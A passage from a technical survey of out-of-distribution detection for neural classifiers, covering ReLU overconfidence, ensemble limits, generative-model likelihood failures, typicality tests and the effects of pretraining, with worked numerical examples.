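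Multiplying an input by a growing number moves it outwards along a straight line. The line can't leave a region and come back, because the points in between would belong to the region too. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the rest widens without limit. Softmax depends only on those gaps, so the top probability approaches 1.

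Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks with convolutions, residual connections and pooling. It requires that no two rows of V be identical, because two classes with identical rows would keep a constant gap between their logits. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for a normally trained network. The result holds for "almost any" direction, except those in which two logits tie for the fastest growth, such as a direction that runs along the boundary between two classes.

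Suppose the input is a single number x and the logits for two classes are (x, −x). For positive x, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If the training examples lie near −1 and 1, an input five times as far from zero gets much higher confidence than any of them.

Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only moves the overconfidence farther out. With T = 1,000, confidence reaches 0.99995 at x = 5,000 instead of x = 5. Energy also fails in this example, dropping from −1.13 at x = 1 to −5.00 at x = 5, which makes the distant input look more familiar. In another network, all the logits might fall in some direction, which would raise the energy, but ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

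Some classifiers do behave as intuition suggests. In a radial basis function network, the logit for class k is

z_k = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where the x_l are the training inputs and the α_kl are learned weights. Far from all the training inputs, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the probabilities are nearly even. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training input satisfies

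r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α / log(1 + Kε))

where α is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. For two classes with γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.05, a distance of 2.16 is enough. SNGP gets its awareness of distance from the same kind of exponential.

### Ensembles settle at a fixed level

Designers hope that the members of a deep ensemble, or the runs of Monte Carlo dropout, will disagree far from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that, for ReLU classifiers, four common uncertainty measures each converge to a fixed value as one input feature grows without limit and the others stay the same. The measures are the largest softmax probability, entropy, mutual information and the variance of the members' probabilities. The proof requires that the matrix mapping inputs to logits has no zero entries in the region each member ends up in.

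If a growing feature raises the two logits of a single network at the same rate, the gap between them stays constant and so does the network's confidence, which may be high or low. If the rates differ, its confidence in one class approaches 100% as the feature grows.

When every member of an ensemble is certain, the mutual information depends only on how their predictions split. If all five members predict "dog", it is 0. If three predict "dog" and two predict "cat", it is 0.67, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69. Once these predictions stop changing, moving the input further from the training data adds no uncertainty.

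Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, describe a related limit. Disagreement among an ensemble's M members can add at most log M to the entropy, or 1.61 for five members, however strange the input is. They tested a five-member CIFAR-10 ensemble on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and images of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their mutual information, which measures the disagreement among members, wasn't systematically higher than that of the familiar images.

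Ulmer and Cinà illustrated their theorem with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ. Uncertainty kept changing in the regions near class boundaries, but a line parallel to one axis usually leaves these regions eventually. For one network, the condition on V failed at about 6% of the plotted points.

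The proof doesn't cover discrete features, such as a patient's blood group, because they can't grow without limit. It also doesn't cover networks with GELUs, a smooth approximation of ReLUs that is common in language models.

### Images can't move away forever

Real images have bounded pixel values, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so two images can be at most √3072, or about 55, apart. The theorem guarantees high confidence only beyond some unknown distance, which may be larger than 55. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't directly apply to images.

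The objection is correct, but high confidence on unfamiliar images is common even within the pixel range, as the earlier result with random noise showed. Li and colleagues describe a small network, trained on ordinary photographs of cars and trucks, that labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The theorem may not explain these cases, but they show that bounded pixel values don't prevent high confidence on unfamiliar images.

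Meinke and Hein (2019) ran a harsher test in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*. They generated 200 images of random noise, then searched a neighbourhood around each for the image on which the classifier was most confident. They had checked that these neighbourhoods contained no training or test images. The table gives AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from the noise, before and after the search.

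| Method | Original noise | Most confident image nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Five-member ensemble | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8% | 0.0% |

For all three methods, every search found an image with higher confidence than the median CIFAR-10 image. These searches test the worst case, and the first column shows that ordinary noise was easy to detect. The danger is therefore greatest when someone is trying to fool the classifier. But a good result on random noise is still weak evidence that a method will detect other images just as far from the training data.

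The objection is much weaker for tables of measurements, the kind of data Ulmer and Cinà were concerned with. If a nurse enters a blood-test result in the wrong unit, the value may be a thousand times too large, and the input can then fall in the region where the theorem applies.

### A guarantee of low confidence far away

Meinke and Hein also found a way to guarantee low confidence far from the training data. They estimate one density for familiar images, p_ID, and another for unfamiliar ones, p_OOD. If s_y is the network's softmax probability for class y and there are K classes, the corrected probability is

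p(y|x) = (s_y × p_ID(x) + p_OOD(x)/K) / (p_ID(x) + p_OOD(x))

The formula is a weighted average of the network's prediction and an even split across the classes. Most of the weight goes to the prediction where familiar images are much denser than unfamiliar ones, and to the even split where they are much sparser. The correction adds the same amount to every class, so it never changes which class has the highest probability.

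The guarantee holds because p_OOD always dominates p_ID at a large enough distance. Each density is a mixture of 100 normal distributions, and every component of p_OOD is wider than every component of p_ID, so p_OOD falls off more slowly. Meinke and Hein give a formula for the distance.

The correction can be applied to the classifier with logits (x, −x). In this example, p_ID is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and p_OOD has the same mean and a standard deviation of 10.

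| Input x | Ordinary confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.50002 |

In the random-noise test on CIFAR-10, the method could guarantee that confidence was at most 11% throughout each searched neighbourhood. Splitting confidence evenly across the ten classes would give 10% each.

The method behind this guarantee needs a broad sample of unfamiliar images, as outlier exposure does. Meinke and Hein used 80 Million Tiny Images. With their method, error on familiar images rose from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100, but by at most 0.2 percentage points on the four other datasets.

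The guarantee also does not cover unfamiliar images that are close to the training data. An image of a fox, for example, may be close to an image of a dog by any distance computed from pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the corrected network reached an AUROC of 94.2%, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary network and 95.3% for outlier exposure. The gain therefore seems to come from training on outliers, which both methods do, rather than from the correction.

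Hein and colleagues had earlier proposed a method without a guarantee. It trains the network on noise images, after first altering the noise at each step to make the network as confident as possible. Meinke and Hein compared a version that started from Tiny Images instead of noise. It withstood the search almost as well, with an AUROC between 95.8% and 100% on the five datasets.

### Generative models can prefer unfamiliar images

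A mixture of normal distributions describes photographs only crudely, but Meinke and Hein used one because they could not control how more powerful density models behave far from the training data. Those more powerful models seem well suited to detection. A generative model learns the density p(x) of whole images without any labels, so a system could flag every image with a low density. Christopher Bishop proposed this in the 1990s.

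*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with Glow, a generative model that computes the density of an image exactly. The paper reports densities in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means the model assigns the image a higher density.

| Training data | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
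|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

In both cases the model assigned the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood, by more than one bit per dimension. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns a typical house number a density about 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The whole distribution of house numbers was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images don't explain the difference.

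Nalisnick and colleagues found the same failure in two kinds of generative model besides Glow, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. It also occurred when they trained Glow on faces or on ImageNet. Stopping training early didn't help, because the gap was present throughout. The failure occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers.

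### Why the likelihoods come out wrong

One reason is that low-variance data can sit in the densest part of a distribution. Suppose each familiar input consists of 100 independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs differ only in having a standard deviation of 0.5. The exact density of the familiar distribution is higher for inputs whose squared values have a smaller sum. That sum is typically about 100 for familiar inputs and 25 for unfamiliar ones, so nearly every unfamiliar input has a higher density than a typical familiar one.

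For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the difference in likelihoods by the averages and variances of the two sets of images, together with the curvature of the model's density.

They also examined how Glow computes its density. The model transforms an image x into a code z that should follow a simple normal distribution. The log density of the image is the log density of z plus a volume term, which measures how much the transformation stretches space around x. House numbers had slightly less likely codes, as unfamiliar images should, but much higher volume terms. The volume term can't be the whole cause, though, because the failure persisted in the simplified version, where that term is the same for every image.

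Aldomà and colleagues cite two other explanations, both based on the images themselves. Serrà and colleagues found that generative models tend to give simpler images higher likelihoods, which fits plain images such as house numbers and digits. Ren and colleagues argued that raw likelihoods mix background statistics with the content that matters, and proposed dividing the raw likelihood by the likelihood under a second model of the background. The explanations are compatible, since a simple image with a smooth background also tends to have low variance.

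### Even the exact density isn't the best score

Better training can't fully solve this problem, because even a perfect density model lacks some of the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the same two distributions as the worked example for J, where familiar inputs come from N(0,1) and unfamiliar ones from N(2,1).

The exact familiar density is highest at 0 and falls off equally on both sides, so a density score ranks inputs by their distance from 0. The likelihood ratio, which is the best possible score, is e^(2x − 2), so it ranks them by x itself. Its AUROC is therefore the 0.92 found in that example, or 0.921 to three places. For the density, let X be a random unfamiliar input and Y a random familiar one. The density ranks the pair correctly when |X| > |Y|, which happens when X − Y and X + Y have the same sign. These two quantities are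 independent, and each is positive with a probability of 0.921, so the density's AUROC is

0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855

The density score loses accuracy because it gives inputs of −2 and 2 the same score. An input of 2 is about 7 times as probable under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while an input of −2 is only about 1/400 as probable. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, J is 0.49 for the density and 0.61 for the likelihood ratio.

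A wrong model of the familiar data can even detect unfamiliar inputs better than the right one. A normal distribution centred on −2 instead of 0 fits the familiar data badly, but its density falls steadily across the range where nearly all the inputs lie. Its AUROC is 0.921, as good as the likelihood ratio's. Li and colleagues note that the best centre for detection is infinitely far to the left. A designer can't exploit this without knowing where the unfamiliar inputs will be. If they came from N(−2,1), the model centred on −2 would have an AUROC of only 0.145.

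Density also depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If the same inputs are stored as squares, these two become 0.01 and 0.81, and the first now has nine times the density of the second. The likelihood ratio between two distributions doesn't change, because squaring the inputs multiplies both distributions' densities at any given input by the same factor.

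The level of detail at which a model learns frequencies also affects which inputs it rates as unusual. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the photographs show dogs and half show cats, each cat breed is 100 times as common as each dog breed. A model that learns how common each breed is would rate every dog as far more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help it detect an unfamiliar object such as an airplane.

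Density can still be a good score if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space, because it then ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does. The same assumption links the Mahalanobis score to that ratio. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the application and on how the data are represented.

### Better density models can be worse detectors

Li and colleagues also looked for this conflict in real networks. They took features from an ImageNet classifier and modelled each class as a normal distribution, as the Mahalanobis score does. They then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats every feature alike. The model fitted familiar images less and less well but became steadily better at detecting images of unseen classes.

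Another test used RealNVP, a relative of Glow, in several sizes, with photographs of faces as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images. The models that fit the faces worst were poor detectors. Detection, measured by AUROC, improved at first with better fit but eventually fell as the likelihood of familiar faces rose.

The third test used a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its error on this task gives an approximate likelihood. Using this likelihood to detect unfamiliar images worked reasonably well for photographs of plants and animals but failed badly for close-up textures. When Li and colleagues added noise to textures, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on that collection. It seems to have learned general skills, such as continuing a pattern, that work just as well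 on unfamiliar images.

The three tests show that a good fit to familiar data doesn't reliably predict how well a model detects unfamiliar data. They don't establish how often the two conflict, because the first two tests each report results for only one unfamiliar dataset and the third gave opposite results on two.

### Typicality and the region where samples fall

One response to these failures is to flag images that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely. The reason is that in many dimensions, almost all samples can lie far from the point of highest density. Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent numbers from N(0,1). The density is highest when all of them are zero, but the length of a random input (the square root of its summed squares) is nearly always within 2 of √3072, which is about 55.4. Almost all samples therefore lie in a thin shell around the densest point.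 Inputs in the region that contains nearly all the samples are called typical.

A typicality test measures how far an input's log likelihood is from the average for familiar data, in either direction. Glow's average for CIFAR-10 was 3.46 bits per dimension, so a house number at 2.39 is about as atypical as an image at 4.5. The test would catch the most striking failures, but it helps less when the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Under a model trained on ImageNet, CIFAR images were only modestly more likely than ImageNet images. In *Forte*, Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) add that errors in the estimated likelihood can make an unfamiliar image look typical.

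Li and colleagues object that the choice of what to measure is arbitrary. In the example above, the input with 3,072 zeros has an atypical length, but the average of its values is 0, which is typical. An input with 3,072 ones has a typical length, but its average is 1, which is about 55 standard deviations too high. A detector that checks only one of these quantities will accept one of the two inputs.

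Measuring several quantities at once partly addresses this problem. Forte, a method from Ganguly and colleagues, does this with features instead of pixels. It passes images through three large networks that learned general features without the classifier's labels. It then describes each test image by its position among the reference images, such as whether it is as close to some reference image as that image's own neighbours are. Finally, it learns how these descriptions vary for familiar images and flags test images whose descriptions don't fit.

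They report better results than earlier methods that use no labels. Their theoretical argument assumes two normal distributions with well-separated means, so it applies better to far-OOD inputs than to near-OOD ones. Some of the descriptions also depend on distances between test images, so the method needs a batch of images rather than a single one.

### Scoring the input and the prediction together

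A density model of the inputs ignores what the system is going to do with them. Aldomà and colleagues argue for using the joint density of input and label instead:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), measures whether the input is plausible, and the second whether the label is plausible given that input. Aldomà and colleagues tested the idea on a mixture of 80% familiar and 20% unfamiliar images, removing the highest-scoring images and measuring accuracy on the rest. Multiplying the softmax confidence by an ideal value of p(x) improved the results substantially. No deployed system has that ideal value, so the experiment shows only how much a good density model could add. They concede that modelling p(x) may be too difficult for complex data such as images and text.

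In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026) apply a joint score to scientific predictions, such as how a fluid will flow. They train one network to make the predictions, and they train a separate diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The diffusion model then estimates how likely a new input and its prediction are as a pair. The system flags the pair if its log likelihood is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small set of training examples.

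Their clearest evidence comes from a mixture of simulated fluid flows. One family of flows had the highest likelihoods when the diffusion model scored the input alone, yet the predictions for it had large errors. The joint likelihood of the input and prediction had an AUROC of 0.992 on this mixture and averaged 0.945 over five scientific datasets. Its weakest result was 0.808, for finding tumours in brain scans. Four other scores computed from the same input-output pairs averaged between 0.906 and 0.927, so much of the benefit may come from including the prediction rather than from using likelihood.

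Raonic and colleagues count an example as positive if the prediction has a large error, whereas for the AUROC values above, an example is positive if the input comes from a different distribution. An unfamiliar flow that the network predicts well should therefore be accepted, which makes the task closer to reducing selective risk than to maximising J. Users of scientific predictions often need this, but these results don't show that the joint likelihood would detect an airplane given to a cat-and-dog classifier. The joint likelihood is also a density, so it depends on how the data are recorded, just as p(x) does.

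## Whether a classifier's uncertainty can show that an input is unfamiliar

When a detector misses unfamiliar inputs, researchers usually try to design a better score. Li and colleagues argue that no score will solve the problem if it comes from a classifier trained only on in-distribution (ID) data. In a position paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, they call this kind of detection "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Their argument has four steps:

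1. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes and has no reason to learn others.
2. Those features may not separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.
3. Uncertainty about an input's label is a different quantity from uncertainty about where the input came from.
4. Some detection errors will therefore remain whatever score the designer computes from that classifier.

The logic is sound, but how many errors remain depends on what the classifier has learned and which unfamiliar inputs it receives. In experiments, the number ranges from almost none to almost all.

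### A classifier has no reason to learn what other classes look like

Li and colleagues trained an image network, ResNet-18, on three classes from CIFAR-10: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of test images correctly. Fur alone is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network didn't need to learn how cats differ from dogs. The features it produced for images of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

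Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They consider training data that all come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite photographs. They divide the information in an image x into class features, which determine the label y, and independent domain features x_d, which show what kind of image it is. An idealised learner chooses a representation z that minimises

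I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is a penalty for storing information about the image, and the second is a reward for information about the label. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to predict the disease. Storing that fact increases the penalty and leaves the reward unchanged, so the best representation has I(x_d; z) = 0.

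Ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalize storing information, so real networks don't behave exactly like this learner, and the theorem is better read as describing a tendency. Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that real networks may compress only partly, and that a detector can perform poorly even when the features contain the domain information.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that the largest logit is lower for a new kind of object mainly because the network finds fewer of the features it knows, not because it detects anything new. In a network trained on six of CIFAR-10's classes, an image from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and an image from the other four classes about six.

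They also trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and tested it on seven others. They blurred the objects in familiar photographs to find which features respond to the object itself. In the unfamiliar photograph with the smallest maximum logit, the logit was about 7.5 below its usual level, and weak activation of object features that normally raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of that difference.

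The hypothesis explains why simple scores often work and predicts when they will fail. The logit stays high if an unfamiliar object activates enough familiar features. For example, an airplane's tail fin might activate the features of a cat in a classifier that associates pointed shapes with cats.

### The useful features are hard to find without unfamiliar examples

To measure how well a network's features can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike ordinary detectors, learns from the features of both kinds of image. They used four networks trained on ImageNet and tested each oracle on held-out images. They call one minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error. On difficult collections such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, even the oracle couldn't clearly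 separate the two groups.

"Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier isn't always the best one. Suppose the images have a single feature, with a value of −2 for one familiar class, 2 for the other and 0 for unfamiliar images. A linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, but the distance to the nearest class average separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. With hundreds of features, a linear classifier can separate them much more easily, so the gap between it and the best classifier may be small in practice. The oracle also used only the last layer before the logits, and earlier layers may keep information that this layer has lost.

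A larger part of the error came from features that didn't help with detection. The researchers repeated the Mahalanobis calculation using only the directions in feature space that worked best for detecting each unfamiliar collection. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, this selection closed nearly all the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. But the best directions differed between collections, and choosing them for ImageNet-OOD made one transformer worse at detecting textures and nature photographs.

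*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) independently found a similar gap on other data. It compared detectors fitted to familiar data with an oracle trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The oracle used 77 measurements of how a network responds when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 test settings, the oracle's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector matched it.

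The gap varied widely. With memos as the unfamiliar class among scanned documents, the oracle reached 0.985 and the Mahalanobis score 0.937. With newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the oracle reached 0.882 and the best detector only 0.60. Balachandran also shows that a faulty test can make a working detector appear to fail. One detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos when they were still in its training data, and 0.911 after he removed them and retrained the network.

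This gap doesn't seem specific to classifiers. Which features matter depends on the unfamiliar inputs, and familiar data don't contain that information. Franc, Paplham and Prusa's proof about learning from familiar data alone applies to every training method, supervised or not. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but those methods also need assumptions about that distribution.

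Designers can still remove part of the error without such assumptions. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces much of the Mahalanobis score's inconsistency between networks to feature vectors that vary widely in length. Scaling every vector to the same length reduces the problem and requires no unfamiliar examples.

### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the origin

Another weakness of scores based on logits is that they measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. Li and colleagues call this label uncertainty and distinguish it from OOD uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. A classifier can be unsure how to label a familiar input and confident in its label for an unfamiliar one.

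Familiar inputs can have high label uncertainty. The ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes are the clearest case, since the AUROC for separating them from unseen classes was only about 0.6. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) finds a similar overlap in networks trained on partly wrong labels, where familiar images that the network mislabels with low confidence score about the same as out-of-distribution (OOD) images. A threshold set to reject unfamiliar inputs therefore also rejects many of these mislabeled images.

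An uncertainty flag alone doesn't show which kind of input caused it. In *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) sort flagged inputs into three groups: out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, inputs near a boundary between classes, and inputs in regions where the classifier often mislabels familiar data.

Unfamiliar inputs can also have low label uncertainty. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on a collection of close-up textures. For the "striped" class, every logit-based score was about as good as chance at detecting that the images were unfamiliar, and a standard network was highly confident about many of the striped images.

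They also measured FPR95 for 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, textures and nature photographs. The average was 66.5% for the softmax score and above 60% for each of maximum logit, energy and entropy. At the softmax average, the joint probability J is 0.32, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip.

The evidence from text is more mixed. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. On SNLI, which contains sentence pairs based on image captions, FPR95 was 95% to 96%, which is what random scores would give. On QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles, FPR95 was 83% to 88%.

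The SNLI result is weak evidence of a failure because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. Its captions are a covariate shift, and confidence is appropriate if the model still labels them correctly. BART's confidence on QNLI is stronger evidence because QNLI is a different task, in which the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

### How large the irreducible error can be

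When an unfamiliar image has the same features as a familiar one, as in feature collapse, no score computed from those features can separate them. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a share q of unfamiliar images have features distributed exactly like those of familiar images, while the rest are perfectly separable. The best score ranks a separable image correctly every time and an indistinguishable one half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

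(1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2

If q is below one half, the highest possible J is 1 − q, which the system reaches by flagging only the separable images. With q = 0.1, AUROC can reach 0.95 and J can reach 0.90. An oracle error of 5% can therefore mean that one in ten unfamiliar images is undetectable.

No general value for q follows from the argument. It appears to be close to 1 for dogs shown to the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It must be small for house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, since ViM reached an AUROC of 99%.

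### What the proposed remedies achieve

Combining features with logits helps only if the scores based on each make different mistakes. Li and colleagues added the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. The sum detected textures better for some networks but had no clear advantage on nature photographs or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, didn't consistently beat either score alone.

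Li and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without outlier exposure, using three random seeds for each. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six unfamiliar collections but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

Outlier exposure caused the drop in accuracy mentioned earlier, of more than 10% on familiar classes in altered conditions, such as blurred or noisy photographs. It also somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary test images. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants the classifier to cope with such changes, but it doesn't show that outlier exposure fails to detect unfamiliar inputs.

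A more obvious fix is to add an "other" class. A classifier trained on cats, dogs and "anything else" can correctly label an airplane as "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

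This was a severe test because it used only two examples of "other", and a broader selection would probably give better results. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that detectors trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs tend to outperform the alternatives, but that they need complete and relevant training data. This requirement is hard to meet in driving, for example, because a carmaker can't collect examples of everything that might appear on a road.

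Li and colleagues' case against ensembles and Bayesian methods is less convincing. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, only one version of the model remains plausible, so the disagreement these methods measure disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer trained to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks. Detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew, and approached that of a single ordinary network.

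The disagreement disappears only if the familiar data settle every parameter that matters. Consider a linear model with uncorrelated features, where each weight has a variance of 1 before training and the noise also has a variance of 1. After training, a weight's variance is

1/(1 + S)

where S is the sum of the feature's squared values over the training data. If the squared values average 1, then 999 examples reduce the variance to 0.001. If no training example activates the feature, S is zero and the variance stays at 1 however many examples there are. An airplane that activates this feature would still produce disagreement. So more familiar data can make these methods worse, as in the three-class test, but it doesn't have to.

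Larger networks trained on more data do better. The table gives FPR95 for a standard ImageNet network and for the largest network compared, ViT-G/14. This is a vision transformer that learned general features from internet-scale data using a method called DINOv2.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
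| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

Using the maximum logit raises J on ImageNet-OOD from 0.19 to 0.52, but the system still accepts nearly half of the unfamiliar images. The oracle's error on the largest network was still above 5%, which in the simple model above corresponds to at least one undetectable image in ten. The best of six ordinary scores had a higher error, and choosing the right features removed much of the difference between it and the oracle.

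Some of the gains from larger training sets also come from making the test inputs more familiar. Among 54 networks, those first trained on ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD photographs, which come from that larger collection.

### Red ink is easier to detect than black ink

The features a classifier learns can also affect which unfamiliar details a detector flags, as Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They named the effect after an experiment in which many volunteers who were counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

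The researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using images without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors would flag images with these marks or charts. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is close in colour to the lesions, than for black ink. The gap was smaller when black ink was grouped with green and purple, with an AUROC of 64% for the group and about 77% for red.

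Most researchers expect the opposite, that inputs become easier to detect as they become less like the training data. Classification accuracy was also 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink marks and 9 points lower on images with black ones.

Anthony and colleagues repeated the comparison with 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. On the real skin images, when the mark didn't resemble a lesion, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for scores based on features and 1.5 points for scores based on the network's confidence. Confidence scores can still be worse detectors despite the smaller drop. On colour charts, the confidence-based softmax score had an AUROC of 57% for lesion-like colours and 55% for others, while the feature-based Mahalanobis score had 97% and 95%.

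A test with chest X-rays gives the best evidence that the classifier's task matters. The researchers trained some networks to recognise enlarged hearts from ordinary X-rays, in which the heart is bright, and others from copies in which they had darkened the heart. They then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. For the networks trained on bright hearts, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 6.3 points lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. For those trained on dark hearts, it was 4.3 points higher for the darkest squares.

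The classifier's task may not explain the whole effect, though. On the skin images, detectors that don't use the classifier lost 6.8 points on average, although the loss varied greatly between methods.

For feature scores, the likely cause is that colour tends to lie along directions in which the features of familiar images already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis score gives little weight to deviations in those directions. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several feature scores. The researchers identified those directions using unfamiliar images with colour charts, so this fix also relies on knowing something about the unfamiliar inputs. Varying the colours during training didn't reliably help.

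The study's findings are limited to marks that are hard to detect, since colour charts that filled more of the image were easy to detect in any colour. Anthony and colleagues also left out large pretrained networks, because those networks' training data probably included the test images or similar ones.

### Whether pretraining answers the argument

Pretraining a network on a broad collection of images encourages it to learn features that a narrow classifier would ignore. Li and colleagues concede that such pretraining generally improves detection. The gains can be large. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports an AUROC of 98.7% for distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, using a pretrained transformer and one example image from each unfamiliar class. That result requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar classes will appear.

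Yang, Kar and colleagues tested pretraining without such examples. They used single-domain datasets, such as tissue slides, satellite photographs or playing cards, and held out a third of each dataset's classes. The table shows FPR95, averaged over ten datasets, for the held-out classes and for images from other domains. The DINOv2 network in the table is a small version.

| Detector | Unseen classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
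|---|---|---|
| Softmax, trained ResNet-50 | 62% | 39% |
| Mahalanobis, trained ResNet-50 | 60% | 16% |
| Nearest neighbours, trained ResNet-50 | 64% | 26% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 left unchanged | 80% | 0.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 trained further on the familiar classes | 62% | 25% |

Without further training, DINOv2 detects almost every image from another domain. After further training on the familiar classes, it misses a quarter of these images but gets better at detecting unseen classes within the familiar domain. This result is stronger evidence than the theorem is that training a classifier discards information useful for detection, because the same network had that information before the further training.

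*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tries to preserve this information by using a pretrained "teacher" network to guide the classifier's training. For images from other domains, the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 fell from 25.6% to 13.9%. The teacher alone reached 1.1% on those images but 81% on unseen classes within the domain. Detecting such classes remains largely unsolved, according to the paper.

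Pretraining therefore works well when the unfamiliar images are of a different kind altogether, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved when they belong to new classes that resemble the familiar ones. Its benefit also supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis, because pretraining works by supplying features that the classifier doesn't learn from the familiar classes alone.

### Whether detecting very different inputs is enough

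Many systems mainly need protection against inputs of entirely the wrong kind, such as a chest X-ray sent by mistake to a classifier of tissue slides. For these systems, the poor results on closely related classes may not matter much.

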